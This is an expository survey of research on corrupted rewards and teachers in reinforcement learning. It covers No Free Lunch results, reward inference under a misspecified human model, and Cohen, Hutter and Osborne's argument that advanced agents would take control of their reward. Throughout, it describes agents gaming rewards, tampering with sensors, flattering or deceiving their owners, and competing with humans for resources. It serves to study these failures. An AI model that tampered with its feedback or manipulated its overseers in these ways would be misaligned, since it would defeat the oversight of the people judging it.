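# Corrupted teachers, corrupted reward signals and agents that manipulate their teacher

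## Learning from a teacher, and how the feedback can go wrong

Programmers can write some goals directly into a machine, such as winning a chess game or holding a room at 20 degrees, but other goals are easy to recognise and hard to write down. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house-cleaning robot, whose designers want a clean house but have no objective measure of cleanliness to put into code. A common solution is to let the machine learn the goal from a teacher, who may be a person or a program that a person has written. The teacher scores the machine's behaviour, shows it what to do or briefly takes over. This kind of learning depends on the teacher being right, the teacher's judgement reaching the machine intact, and the machine not interfering with the teacher or the feedback. Research on corrupted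 teachers and corrupted reward signals studies what a machine can still learn when one of these conditions fails, and what designers can do about it. Most of this work is mathematical, and it uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by collecting rewards.

### Agents, rewards and regret

The program that learns is the *agent*, and everything it deals with is its *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that represents how well things are going. What counts as a state depends on the job. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) suggests that for a robot vacuum cleaner, the state may be the position of the dirt and of any obstacles.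 For an agent acting in the wider world, it may be the state of the whole universe. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the set-up is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

The agent's task is to find a policy with a high total reward over time, and the usual total gives later rewards less weight:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

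Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. We can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at the next step, so the agent has about 1/(1 − γ) steps left on average. This number is called its *planning horizon*, and it is about 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 20 steps for γ = 0.95. With γ = 0, the agent is myopic and considers only the immediate reward.

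*Regret* is the standard measure of how well an agent has learned. It is the expected total reward of the best policy for the agent's actual environment, minus the agent's own expected total reward. The best policy is the one that someone who knew the environment from the start would follow. A learner can rarely bring regret to zero, because it makes mistakes while finding things out, so theorists usually ask only that regret grow more slowly than the horizon, which is the number of steps the agent acts for. They call such regret *sublinear* and take it as the mark of an agent that learns its environment. For example, an agent that loses 100 units of reward over 10,000 steps and 1,000 units over a million has cut its loss per step from a hundredth of a unit to a thousandth. If regret grows in proportion to the horizon, the agent keeps losing reward at the same rate forever.

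### Why trial and error is not enough

An agent without a teacher learns by trying actions and seeing what follows. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a small example to show that this cannot work in general. The agent starts in a state s₁ with two actions, a and b. As long as it takes a, it gets a reward of 1 at every step. If it ever takes b, it moves to a state s₂, where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped, so the agent cannot find out which environment it is in without risking s₂. The state s₂ is a *trap*, meaning that an agent that enters it can never recover the long-run value it has lost, and its regret grows in proportion to the horizon.

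Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, so it must choose the same way in both. Suppose it picks a with probability p. A wrong first move loses about T units of reward over T steps, so expected regret is at least about (1 − p)T where b is fatal and at least about pT where a is fatal. These bounds add up to T, so one of them is at least T/2, whatever the value of p. Tossing a coin makes the two bounds equal without lowering their sum. The first step reveals exactly which environment the agent is in, but by then an agent that guessed wrong has already made the fatal move.

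In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) restate the difficulty as the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action may lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it.

Much of learning theory avoids the problem of traps by assumption. Some work assumes that the environment has none. Other work divides time into episodes and resets the agent to the start after each one, or judges the agent only on how it acts from whatever state it has reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by that last standard, an agent that has entered Hell is a success, because every action there is as good as any other. Kosoy adds that algorithms with episodic guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter if the guarantees cover a wide enough class of environments. That is acceptable in a video game, but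 it rules the methods out for surgery or flying a spacecraft unless a simulation captures everything that matters about the real task.

The agent lacks prior knowledge, which people already have for any task they can do. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalise, so Kosoy puts a person in the loop instead of trying to write it all down. In the two-environment example, a single consultation is enough. The agent hands its first move to an advisor who knows the environment, and the advisor takes action a. If the agent can count on the advisor never to step into a trap, it now knows that a is safe and can carry on alone with no regret. A teacher who only gave rewards would be useless here, because the agent would receive the reward for b only after taking b.

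In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that even with a sound mentor (their word for the teacher), any algorithm in general either queries the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when there is no risk of catastrophe, both the regret and the rate of queries can fall towards zero. In the later paper with the Heaven or Hell problem, Plaut and colleagues extend this result to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments with infinitely many states, provided that lessons from one state transfer to similar ones. They measure regret against the mentor, though, so an agent that follows a reckless mentor into a catastrophe has no regret by that measure.

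The essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states the general limit. If the same action is a trap in some possible worlds and necessary for success in others, and nothing observable distinguishes these worlds beforehand, then no agent can guarantee a good result beyond what its prior knowledge allows. The agent's safety in the example therefore depends entirely on the advisor's knowledge. If the agent asks for help and the advisor takes b where b is fatal, the agent is in the trap after one step.

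### Four ways of teaching

A teacher can pass on knowledge in several forms. With *reward*, a person or program assigns a number to the agent's current state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. With *ratings*, a person evaluates a situation or compares two stretches of behaviour, and the agent infers from these judgements what to aim for. With *demonstration*, the agent watches somebody who knows the goal and infers which rewards would make sense of that person's actions. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. With *delegation*, the agent can let the advisor choose the next action at any step, and it then sees the choice.

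Delegation comes in two versions. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the advisor sees the reward, so the agent has to learn both the goal and the dangers from the advisor. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the agent also sees the reward and needs the advisor mainly to avoid traps. If something goes wrong with the advisor, the first agent can lose both its goal and its safety.

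### Three ways for the feedback to fail

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one reward, but we need two to describe failures in feedback. The *true reward* is what a state is worth according to the designers' intentions. The *observed reward* is the number the agent receives. A state is *corrupt* if the observed reward there doesn't match the true reward, or if the teacher's advice there is unreliable.

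Most reinforcement-learning methods cope with a noisy reward, because errors in both directions cancel out over many observations. But a corrupt state can give the same wrong reward on every visit, as Everitt and colleagues stress in their 2017 paper, and repeated observations then only make the agent more confident in the wrong value.

The simplest failure is a mistaken teacher. Everitt and colleagues recall an agent that Amodei and Clark trained in 2016 on a boat-racing game. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high score while it lost every race. Nobody had interfered with the score, but it counted the wrong thing. An advisor who does not know that a bridge is down is mistaken in the same sense. This kind of error does not depend on the agent influencing its teacher, and it would exist even if the agent had never been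 switched on. But the agent can affect how much harm the error does, because an agent that searches hard for reward will tend to find the situations where its teacher gives too much reward and stay in them.

The *feedback channel*, everything between the teacher's judgement and the data the agent receives, can fail even when the teacher is right. It may simply break, as in another example from the 2017 paper, where a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The agent may also tamper with the channel, which is usually called *wireheading* when the aim is a high observed reward. The word recalls a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats. The rats kept pressing the button that delivered the current and forgot to eat and sleep.

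A breakdown can happen without any action by the agent, whereas tampering requires the agent to act on equipment rather than on a person. The two can be hard to separate. The robot may step into the shower by accident the first time, but if it goes back for the reward, its policy now exploits the sensor fault.

*MONA* (2025) contains a toy example of tampering. An agent on a grid earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode ends when a camera detects a block going into the hole, so the designers expect to give the reward only once. The agent can push a block in front of the camera to obstruct its view, and can then collect the reward more than once.

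Finally, the agent may change the teacher. It can flatter, frighten, wear down or deceive the person who judges it, so that the feedback is wrong even though the channel carrying it works correctly. Deception belongs here because the agent causes the teacher's mistake, as when a robot hides dirt and its owner overlooks it. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a cruder possibility, in which some other entity takes the operator's place. By definition, this kind of failure requires that the agent's actions affect the teacher, but the agent need not plan it. Stuart Russell has suggested that social-media algorithms get more "likes" by influencing their users' emotional state. Everitt and colleagues cite this as a hypothesis in the reward-tampering paper. They count it as a case of present-day systems tampering with their own reward if it is true and if the algorithms' task is to serve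 useful content.

In all these cases, the agent may see the same data, a number that is too high. That is a good reason to study them together, as the 2017 paper does under the term reward corruption. The reward-tampering paper separates errors like the one in the boat race, which it calls "gaming", from interference with the reward process itself. This distinction is useful for choosing remedies, because a better scoring rule would have fixed the boat's behavior but does nothing to stop an agent that can alter its scores.

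### A cleaning robot

To illustrate the differences, suppose a robot cleans a living room and its owner rates the result from 0 to 1 on a touch screen by the door. The robot's observed reward is whatever score the screen transmits. The robot can bring about any of three states and stay in it indefinitely.

| State | True reward | Observed reward | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room clean | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
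| Screen taped over | 0 | 1 | the channel |
| Owner flattered | 0.3 | 0.9 | the teacher |

When the room is clean, the owner finds it good, if not perfect, and gives it 0.8. To reach the taped state, the robot leaves the dirt where it is and sticks a strip of tape across the screen, which registers as a finger resting on the top mark. The owner may be furious, but the owner's opinion no longer gets through. In the flattered state the robot has done a little cleaning and a lot of complimenting, and the owner gives 0.9 to a room worth 0.3, and means it. (The formal model of the 2017 paper, the corrupt-reward Markov decision process, expresses such a table as a function from true to observed rewards.)

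A robot that maximises observed reward compares 0.8, 1 and 0.9, and tapes the screen to get the 1. Its true reward is 0. Everitt and colleagues count regret in true reward, so the robot's regret is 0.8 at every step, or 80 units over 100 steps and 800 over 1,000. Regret also grows linearly when an agent is caught in a trap, but this robot could peel off the tape at any moment and start cleaning. It stays because the observed reward is highest there. The observed rewards rank the three states in the reverse of their true order.

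Suppose the manufacturer now fits a screen that the robot cannot fool with tape. The highest mark still available is 0.9, which the robot gets by flattery, so its regret falls from 0.8 to 0.5 per step. Making the owner immune to flattery but keeping the old screen would achieve nothing, because the robot would keep using tape.

Whether the robot tapes the screen also depends on its planning horizon. If we ignore flattery and assume that taping takes five steps, during which the robot receives no reward, then cleaning from the start has an observed value of 0.8/(1 − γ) and taping has γ⁵/(1 − γ). Taping has the higher value when γ⁵ exceeds 0.8, which requires a γ above about 0.956. A robot with γ = 0.95, which looks about 20 steps ahead, therefore cleans the room, while the same robot with γ = 0.99, which looks about 100 steps ahead, tapes the screen.

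A robot designed to pursue the true reward, and to treat the marks only as evidence about it, could still go wrong. Its evidence is the marks 0.8, 1 and 0.9, which fit equally well whether the tape has spoiled the signal or the owner wanted a taped screen.

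## What cannot be learned when the reward signal or the teacher may be wrong

The cleaning robot's marks fit more than one account of what its owner wants. This problem is general, as Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 by proving that no agent can count on doing better than chance if nothing restricts how observed rewards may differ from true ones. An agent that learns by watching a person faces a similar limit when the person makes mistakes.

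### A model of corrupt rewards

A *corrupt-reward Markov decision process*, or CRMDP, is an ordinary Markov decision process with a *corruption function* C added. This function takes a state s and its true reward R(s), and returns the observed reward R̂(s):

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

There are finitely many states and actions, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. When the robot's room is clean, the corruption function C returns the true reward unchanged. When there is tape on the screen, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is, and when the owner feels flattered, it turns 0.3 into 0.9. The model doesn't specify why a reward is wrong, so it covers software bugs, broken sensors and deceived owners. It assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that each state corrupts rewards in the same way on every visit. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if either assumption fails,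 for example because the agent's actions change the corruption function.

The agent sees states and observed rewards but never true rewards. Everitt and colleagues define a *class* of CRMDPs as a set of candidate environments, and the agent knows the class but not which member it is in. Regret is undiscounted, and the agent's *worst-case regret is* the largest regret it has in any member of the class. This standard is demanding because a single environment with high regret makes the worst-case regret high, however unlikely that environment is.

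### The No Free Lunch theorem

The theorem applies when rewards can take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and the class contains every possible true reward function combined with every possible corruption function. Any policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues named the theorem after similar "No Free Lunch" theorems about optimisation.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Take any environment with true rewards R and corruption function C. In the mirror image, a state that was worth R(s) is worth 1 − R(s), so the best states become the worst. The mirror image also has its own corruption function, which reverses the true reward back before applying C. The observed reward is therefore

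C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(s, R(s)),

exactly as in the original. The class contains all functions, so it contains both environments.

The agent observes the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. At every step, its true rewards in the original and the mirror image add up to 1. If its expected total true reward over t steps is G in the original, it is t − G in the mirror image.

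Now let H be the highest total that any policy can reach in the original, and L the lowest. The policy that does worst in the original does best in the mirror image, where it collects t − L. This gives the agent's two regrets:

- in the original, H − G
- in the mirror image, (t − L) − (t − G) = G − L

When we add the two regrets, G cancels and the sum is H − L. They cannot both be smaller than (H − L)/2, so the agent's regret is at least (H − L)/2 in one of the two environments. Finally, we pick the environment in which the gap H − L is largest. No policy's regret can exceed that gap in any environment of the class, and every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of it.

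In the mirror image, the cleaning robot's true rewards change from 0.8 to 0.2 for the clean room, from 0 to 1 for the taped screen, and from 0.3 to 0.7 for the flattered owner, while the marks stay the same. Ignoring the time it takes to reach a state, the totals over 100 steps are as follows.

| Robot's policy | True reward, original | True reward, mirror image | Regret, original | Regret, mirror image |
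|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Tape the screen | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Flatter the owner | 30 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Toss a coin between cleaning and taping | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The regrets in each row add up to 80, so no policy can keep both below 40. If these are the only two environments, the robot can do no better than the coin toss, which has a regret of 40 in each. An owner who wants tape on his screen is hard to imagine, but the robot cannot rule him out from the marks alone. It would also need to know something about owners.

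The full class is worse for the robot. It includes environments where one state is worth 1 and another is worth 0, so the largest gap over 100 steps is 100, and by the theorem every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 50. With three states, a direct calculation gives a higher bound. However the robot responds to its marks, it spends at most a third of its time, on average, in at least one of the states. The class contains an environment with the same marks where that state is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, and there the robot loses on average at least two thirds of the 100 available units, or about 67. A robot that ignores the marks, picks one of the three states at random and stays there never has a higher average loss than this, so no way of using the marks gives a better worst-case guarantee than choosing at random.

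In the earlier example with a trap, the agent learned which environment it was in after one step, although by then it could be too late. Here the agent can visit every state as often as it likes and still never learn which environment it is in. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with the house robot in the shower. If the robot becomes suspicious of the shower and bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be corrupt and the reward for showering correct.

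They do not find the theorem surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true rewards. Designers therefore have to give up the assumption that every kind of corruption is possible and say in what way the observed reward can be trusted.

### Why limited corruption is still a problem

Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states rather than the distance between the observed reward and the true one, because the two can be far apart in all of their examples, as they can with the taped screen. They assume that the designers know some states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory and engineers have checked the equipment, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt.

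They also make the environment easy for the agent. It can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps, and it can stay in any state for any length of time. High rewards are common. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more. This excludes environments where the only valuable state is corrupt and looks worthless, since no agent could be expected to find it. Few real tasks are this easy, which makes a negative result that holds here stronger.

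Everitt and colleagues consider two agents. One is an ordinary reinforcement learner that maximises observed reward. The other is *Bayesian*, which means that it starts with a probability for every environment in the class and revises these probabilities as it gathers evidence. It treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises expected true reward, so it will avoid a state with a high observed reward if it has reason to think that the state is corrupt. We might expect it to do much better. But for any number of risky states from two upwards, there is a class that satisfies all of these assumptions and in which both agents have an average regret per step that approaches

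1 − 1/(number of risky states).

This is 0.9 with ten risky states and 0.99 with a hundred, when the most that any agent could lose is 1.

For example, suppose five rooms show rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and up to two of them may be corrupt. The ordinary learner settles in the room that shows 1. The Bayesian agent has all the evidence it will ever get once it has visited every room. Suppose it considers corruption unlikely and also prefers the room that shows 1. The class contains an environment where that room is really worth 0.2 and the room that shows 0.2 is worth 1. Only two rooms are corrupt, high rewards are as common as before, and the agent sees the same numbers. In that environment, it therefore stays in the room worth 0.2 and loses 0.8 at every step.

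Making the agent more suspicious does not solve the problem. An agent that distrusts perfect scores and settles for the room that shows 0.8 does badly in an environment where that room is worth 0.2 and the room that shows 0.2 is worth 1. An agent so suspicious that it prefers the room with the lowest observed reward loses 0.8 in the environment where nothing is corrupt. The argument holds only if there are at least two corrupt states, one that looks better than it is and one that hides the best reward, and if the agent has a single favourite once it has seen everything, which is true for almost all starting probabilities.

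The Bayesian agent reasons correctly. By definition it maximizes expected true reward given its beliefs, so it does well on average if corruption is as rare as it believes. The theorem concerns the case where the agent thought the real environment unlikely and no observation could correct that belief. How much this matters depends on how much the designers trust the agent's starting probabilities.

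Everitt and colleagues tested the ordinary learner in a small simulation. The agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles, where empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1, goal tiles gave 0.9, and one corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. They trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, for a million steps in each of 100 runs. With one goal tile, its observed reward averaged 0.923 and its true reward averaged 0.0085. It would have received more than ten times as much true reward by standing still on an empty tile. With four goal tiles, its true reward was still only 0.0092, because it had no reason to leave the corrupt tile.

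Both agents learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state, where the corruption affects what they see. Designers could instead use decoupled feedback, which tells the agent about a state while it is somewhere else. Or they could use quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among many states with high observed rewards instead of settling on one. If only a few of those states are corrupt, the agent is unlikely to pick one of them.

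### Goals and mistakes look the same from outside

An agent can also infer the reward from a teacher's behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but the inferred reward function can itself be corrupt if the teacher is not fully rational (*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, 2019). Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone does not contain enough information to work out both the teacher's goals and the teacher's mistakes.

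Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The *planner* p represents everything between wanting and doing, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the person's behaviour is p(R). To make the agent's task as easy as possible, they assume that it already knows this behaviour, π, in every state, so it could learn nothing new from more observation. The agent looks for a planner and a reward function with p(R) = π.

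Even so, every reward function R fits the policy π, because we can pair R with a planner that ignores it and always returns π.

Suppose a robot watches its owner, who scrubs the kitchen every Saturday and leaves dishes in the sink on weeknights. Most of us would say he wants a clean kitchen but is too tired to wash up after work. But he may want exactly this routine, dishes included, and be carrying it out perfectly. He may do all this without wanting anything, or he may want a dirty kitchen and be very bad at getting one. These explanations all predict the same behaviour, but they differ in what the robot should do about the dishes.

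Researchers already knew of other, less serious ways in which behaviour fails to determine the reward function. Doubling every reward leaves the same policies best, so it doesn't matter that the agent cannot tell the difference. The same actions may also be best under two reward functions in one environment but not in another, and the agent can then learn more by watching the person in new environments. Watching in new environments does not help to separate the person's goals from their mistakes, because in every environment, every reward function has a planner that fits the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply the No Free Lunch theorem by treating the person's behaviour as a corrupted version of ideal behaviour. Whatever the agent does, its regret is at least half the maximum for some reward function consistent with everything it has seen.

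Of course, infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists deal with this by preferring simple ones. This preference is known as Occam's razor, and it is enough to avoid many No Free Lunch results. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits gives us a program for π, because we only have to apply the planner to the reward function, and that takes very little code. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum, since we can write each of them by adding a line or two to a program for π:

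- The person wants nothing, and the planner returns π regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The person is perfectly irrational, always chooses the action with the lowest reward, and has a reward of −1 for doing whatever π prescribes.

The same trick works on the explanation we would consider reasonable. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it plans, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

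These results assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character, but they would already need to know that explanation. Measures of simplicity that also count running time do not solve the problem either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, so that Occam's razor would favour the absurd ones. They argue that a reasonable explanation must specify how strong each bias is. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. I think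 the conjecture is plausible, but the main result does not depend on it. Even if it is false, the reasonable explanation is only about as simple as its reversal, and an agent that maximises the reversed reward does as badly as possible for the person.

One objection is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and which mistakes are normal. They call these *normative assumptions*. An agent cannot learn them by observing behaviour, so designers would have to build some of them in.

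Designers could also look beyond behaviour to how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show what this could add. Alice has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when she is likely to win or likely to lose. We would still need to know what each part of the procedure stands for, which is difficult when the procedure is in a human brain.

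### When the model of the teacher is slightly wrong

In practice, most methods fix the planner in advance. The usual choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, where a person takes an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the action's long-run value, and β determines how reliably the person picks the best action. Such a person makes random errors, but rarely ones that lose much value. Real people's errors are often systematic, so this model is wrong, and the important question is how much harm that does.

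The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a wrong model of the teacher can badly mislead an agent about the reward. When the agent knew which bias a simulated person had, the bias sometimes made the reward harder to infer and sometimes easier. When the agent assumed Boltzmann rationality regardless of the bias, its inference suffered much more than it had from the biases themselves. In one example, a grid has one reward at the top and another at the bottom, and the person looks at most four steps ahead. She sees only the bottom reward and walks towards it. An agent that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

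A model of human choice can also fail for people who plan well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of somebody who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or dislike it and eat them for her health. A common method for learning rewards shows a person two short stretches of behaviour and assumes that she tends to choose the one containing more reward. But people also care about where a stretch leads. If one stretch ends just short of a goal, a person may prefer it although nothing good has happened yet. The agent then learns that being just short of the goal is good in itself.

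Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that this error can do harm, even though it rewards the agent for making progress. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can move on to the goal, which has a large reward M and sends it back to the common state, or it can stay and lose 1 at every step, which is the worst thing it can do.

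With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a round trip lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the agent has learned all the rewards correctly except that it believes the intermediate state is worth 1 instead of −1. A round trip now seems to earn about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state seems to earn 1 per step. So the agent stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step.

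Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however small, the agent ends up in this worst case if M is large enough and ε small enough. The common learning method can confuse the two more than slightly. Suppose people judge a stretch by its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends, and the method only compares single steps from the same starting point. With unlimited data, it then learns each state's value instead of its reward, apart from a constant. The agent then gets stuck even if M is only a little above 1, as long as ε is small.

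These theorems about severe failure apply only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily linger in states that lead to them. They point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Reward learning should drop the assumption that people judge a stretch of behaviour only by the reward inside it. A model that also includes what people expect to happen next would be more accurate, but in environments like the three-state example, the model would have to separate ends from means almost perfectly.

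One would hope that a nearly correct model of people at least leads to nearly correct goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that this can fail, but also found conditions under which it holds. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person who differs from the assumed model by as little as we like, and whose real reward is still far from the one that the agent infers. The construction puts the person's bias on precisely the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely to happen in practice. Under two further assumptions they prove a reassuring bound:

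expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model

The model's error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far its predicted action probabilities are from the person's real ones. Halving it halves the bound on the reward error. The constant c comes from the assumption that behaviour responds smoothly to reward. Roughly, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues show that this assumption can fail even in a simple navigation problem. They also assume that only one reward function fits the data best. In their experiments, which included demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

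In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the agent is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or about how actions change the environment, there is no guarantee that the reward function it infers is less than 0.5 from the true one. Two reward functions that far apart have almost nothing in common. These results cover Boltzmann rationality, perfect rationality and a third standard model. A wrong value of β, by contrast, does not affect the inferred ranking of policies.

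A small error in the discount factor can make an agent badly wrong about a person's reward function. Suppose that a person has γ = 0.98, and that we change her reward function so that she gains 980 units whenever she enters the living room and loses 1,000 when she leaves it one step later. She discounts the later loss to 980, so the change cancels out and she behaves exactly as before. If she had γ = 0.99, she would discount the loss only to 990, and every visit would lower her total reward by 10 units, which may outweigh everything else she cares about. An agent that wrongly assumes γ = 0.99 sees the same behaviour with and without the change, although under that assumption the two reward functions should lead to very different behaviour. The agent must therefore be badly wrong about at least one of them.

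The two papers are consistent. Hong and colleagues rule out such pairs of reward functions by assuming that only one fits best, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward function the person might have. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, as Hong and colleagues do, because two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. I find this objection convincing about guarantees, but the experiments are some evidence that ordinary biases are less harmful than the worst case.

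Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid the worst cases by restricting the reward functions the agent considers, so that pairs like the one in the living room never arise. The restricted set would still have to include the person's real reward function, and the agent cannot check that it does by watching her behavior.

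## Why an agent may interfere with its teacher

The learner on the grid of 25 tiles found its corrupt tile by chance and then stayed on it. An agent that plans ahead can have a reason to look for such a tile, or to make one. Some agents interfere because a corrupted signal gives them more reward. Others interfere because their actions affect which goal they end up with, and an easy goal yields more reward than a hard one.

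### The state or the signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards will try to take control of those rewards. Their argument begins with a teacher that never makes a mistake, a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. Cohen explains the setup in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect the reward.

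After a while, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward could equal the number on the box or the number in the camera's picture, since the two have always been the same. If the box determines the reward, the agent should improve the world, but if the camera does, it only needs to control the picture.

A rational agent therefore has a reason to run a test. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter suggest that it could put a piece of paper with a different number between the camera and the box. The reward must then match the paper, because the agent gets its reward from the camera. The agent has now received a reward that differed from the number on the box, so it drops the box hypothesis and concentrates on what the camera captures. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent may believe that sending the reward is what satisfied its designers, and that no observation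 can prove this belief wrong.

The agent would do more than put a piece of paper in front of the camera, because it now aims for the camera to record a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to lower the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person damages the camera. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect such an agent to compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and to win.

A person watching the test would say that the box still counts and that the paper only spoiled the reading. The agent could consider this hypothesis too, but the test would neither refute nor support it. The cleaning robot was in the same position with its marks.

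The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does, and this includes hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It understands what it can gain and lose by learning more, and it acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal that its designers intended (the box) over the signal (the camera).
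4. An experiment that separates the two costs little, whichever of them is the real goal.
5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions establish the agent's motive, and the last two concern whether it can succeed against people who try to stop it. The fifth does not hold for a program that can only make chess moves. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigns a probability to each assumption and argues that the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is above 35 per cent.

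The first and third assumptions are the most open to dispute. Designers might be able to bias the agent towards the box hypothesis, but the further ahead the agent plans, the stronger the bias must be. Suppose the box is stuck at 0.6, the agent plans over 100 steps, and it loses 1 unit of reward by preparing the paper. If the camera determines the reward, a paper marked 1 brings an extra 0.4 at every step, or 40 units in total. The test is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above 1 in 40. Over 10,000 steps, the possible gain is 4,000 units, and a probability above 1 in 4,000 is enough. This effect of long planning is one reason some researchers propose short-sighted agents as a remedy.

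Critics of the first assumption question whether training with rewards produces agents that seek reward at all. They point out that someone who plays a video game may know exactly how the console counts points and still not want to get them by cheating. Cohen replies that the player's deeper motives don't matter, because an agent that revises its idea of success according to the rewards it observes, and then pursues success, is deliberately pursuing reward. The critics answer that a capable agent can learn from experience how to achieve its goals without changing the goals themselves. Both sides can be right about different agents. Cohen's argument is persuasive for agents that learn their goals from their rewards, but we can only find out how many do by studying trained systems.

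### When the agent misreads its teacher

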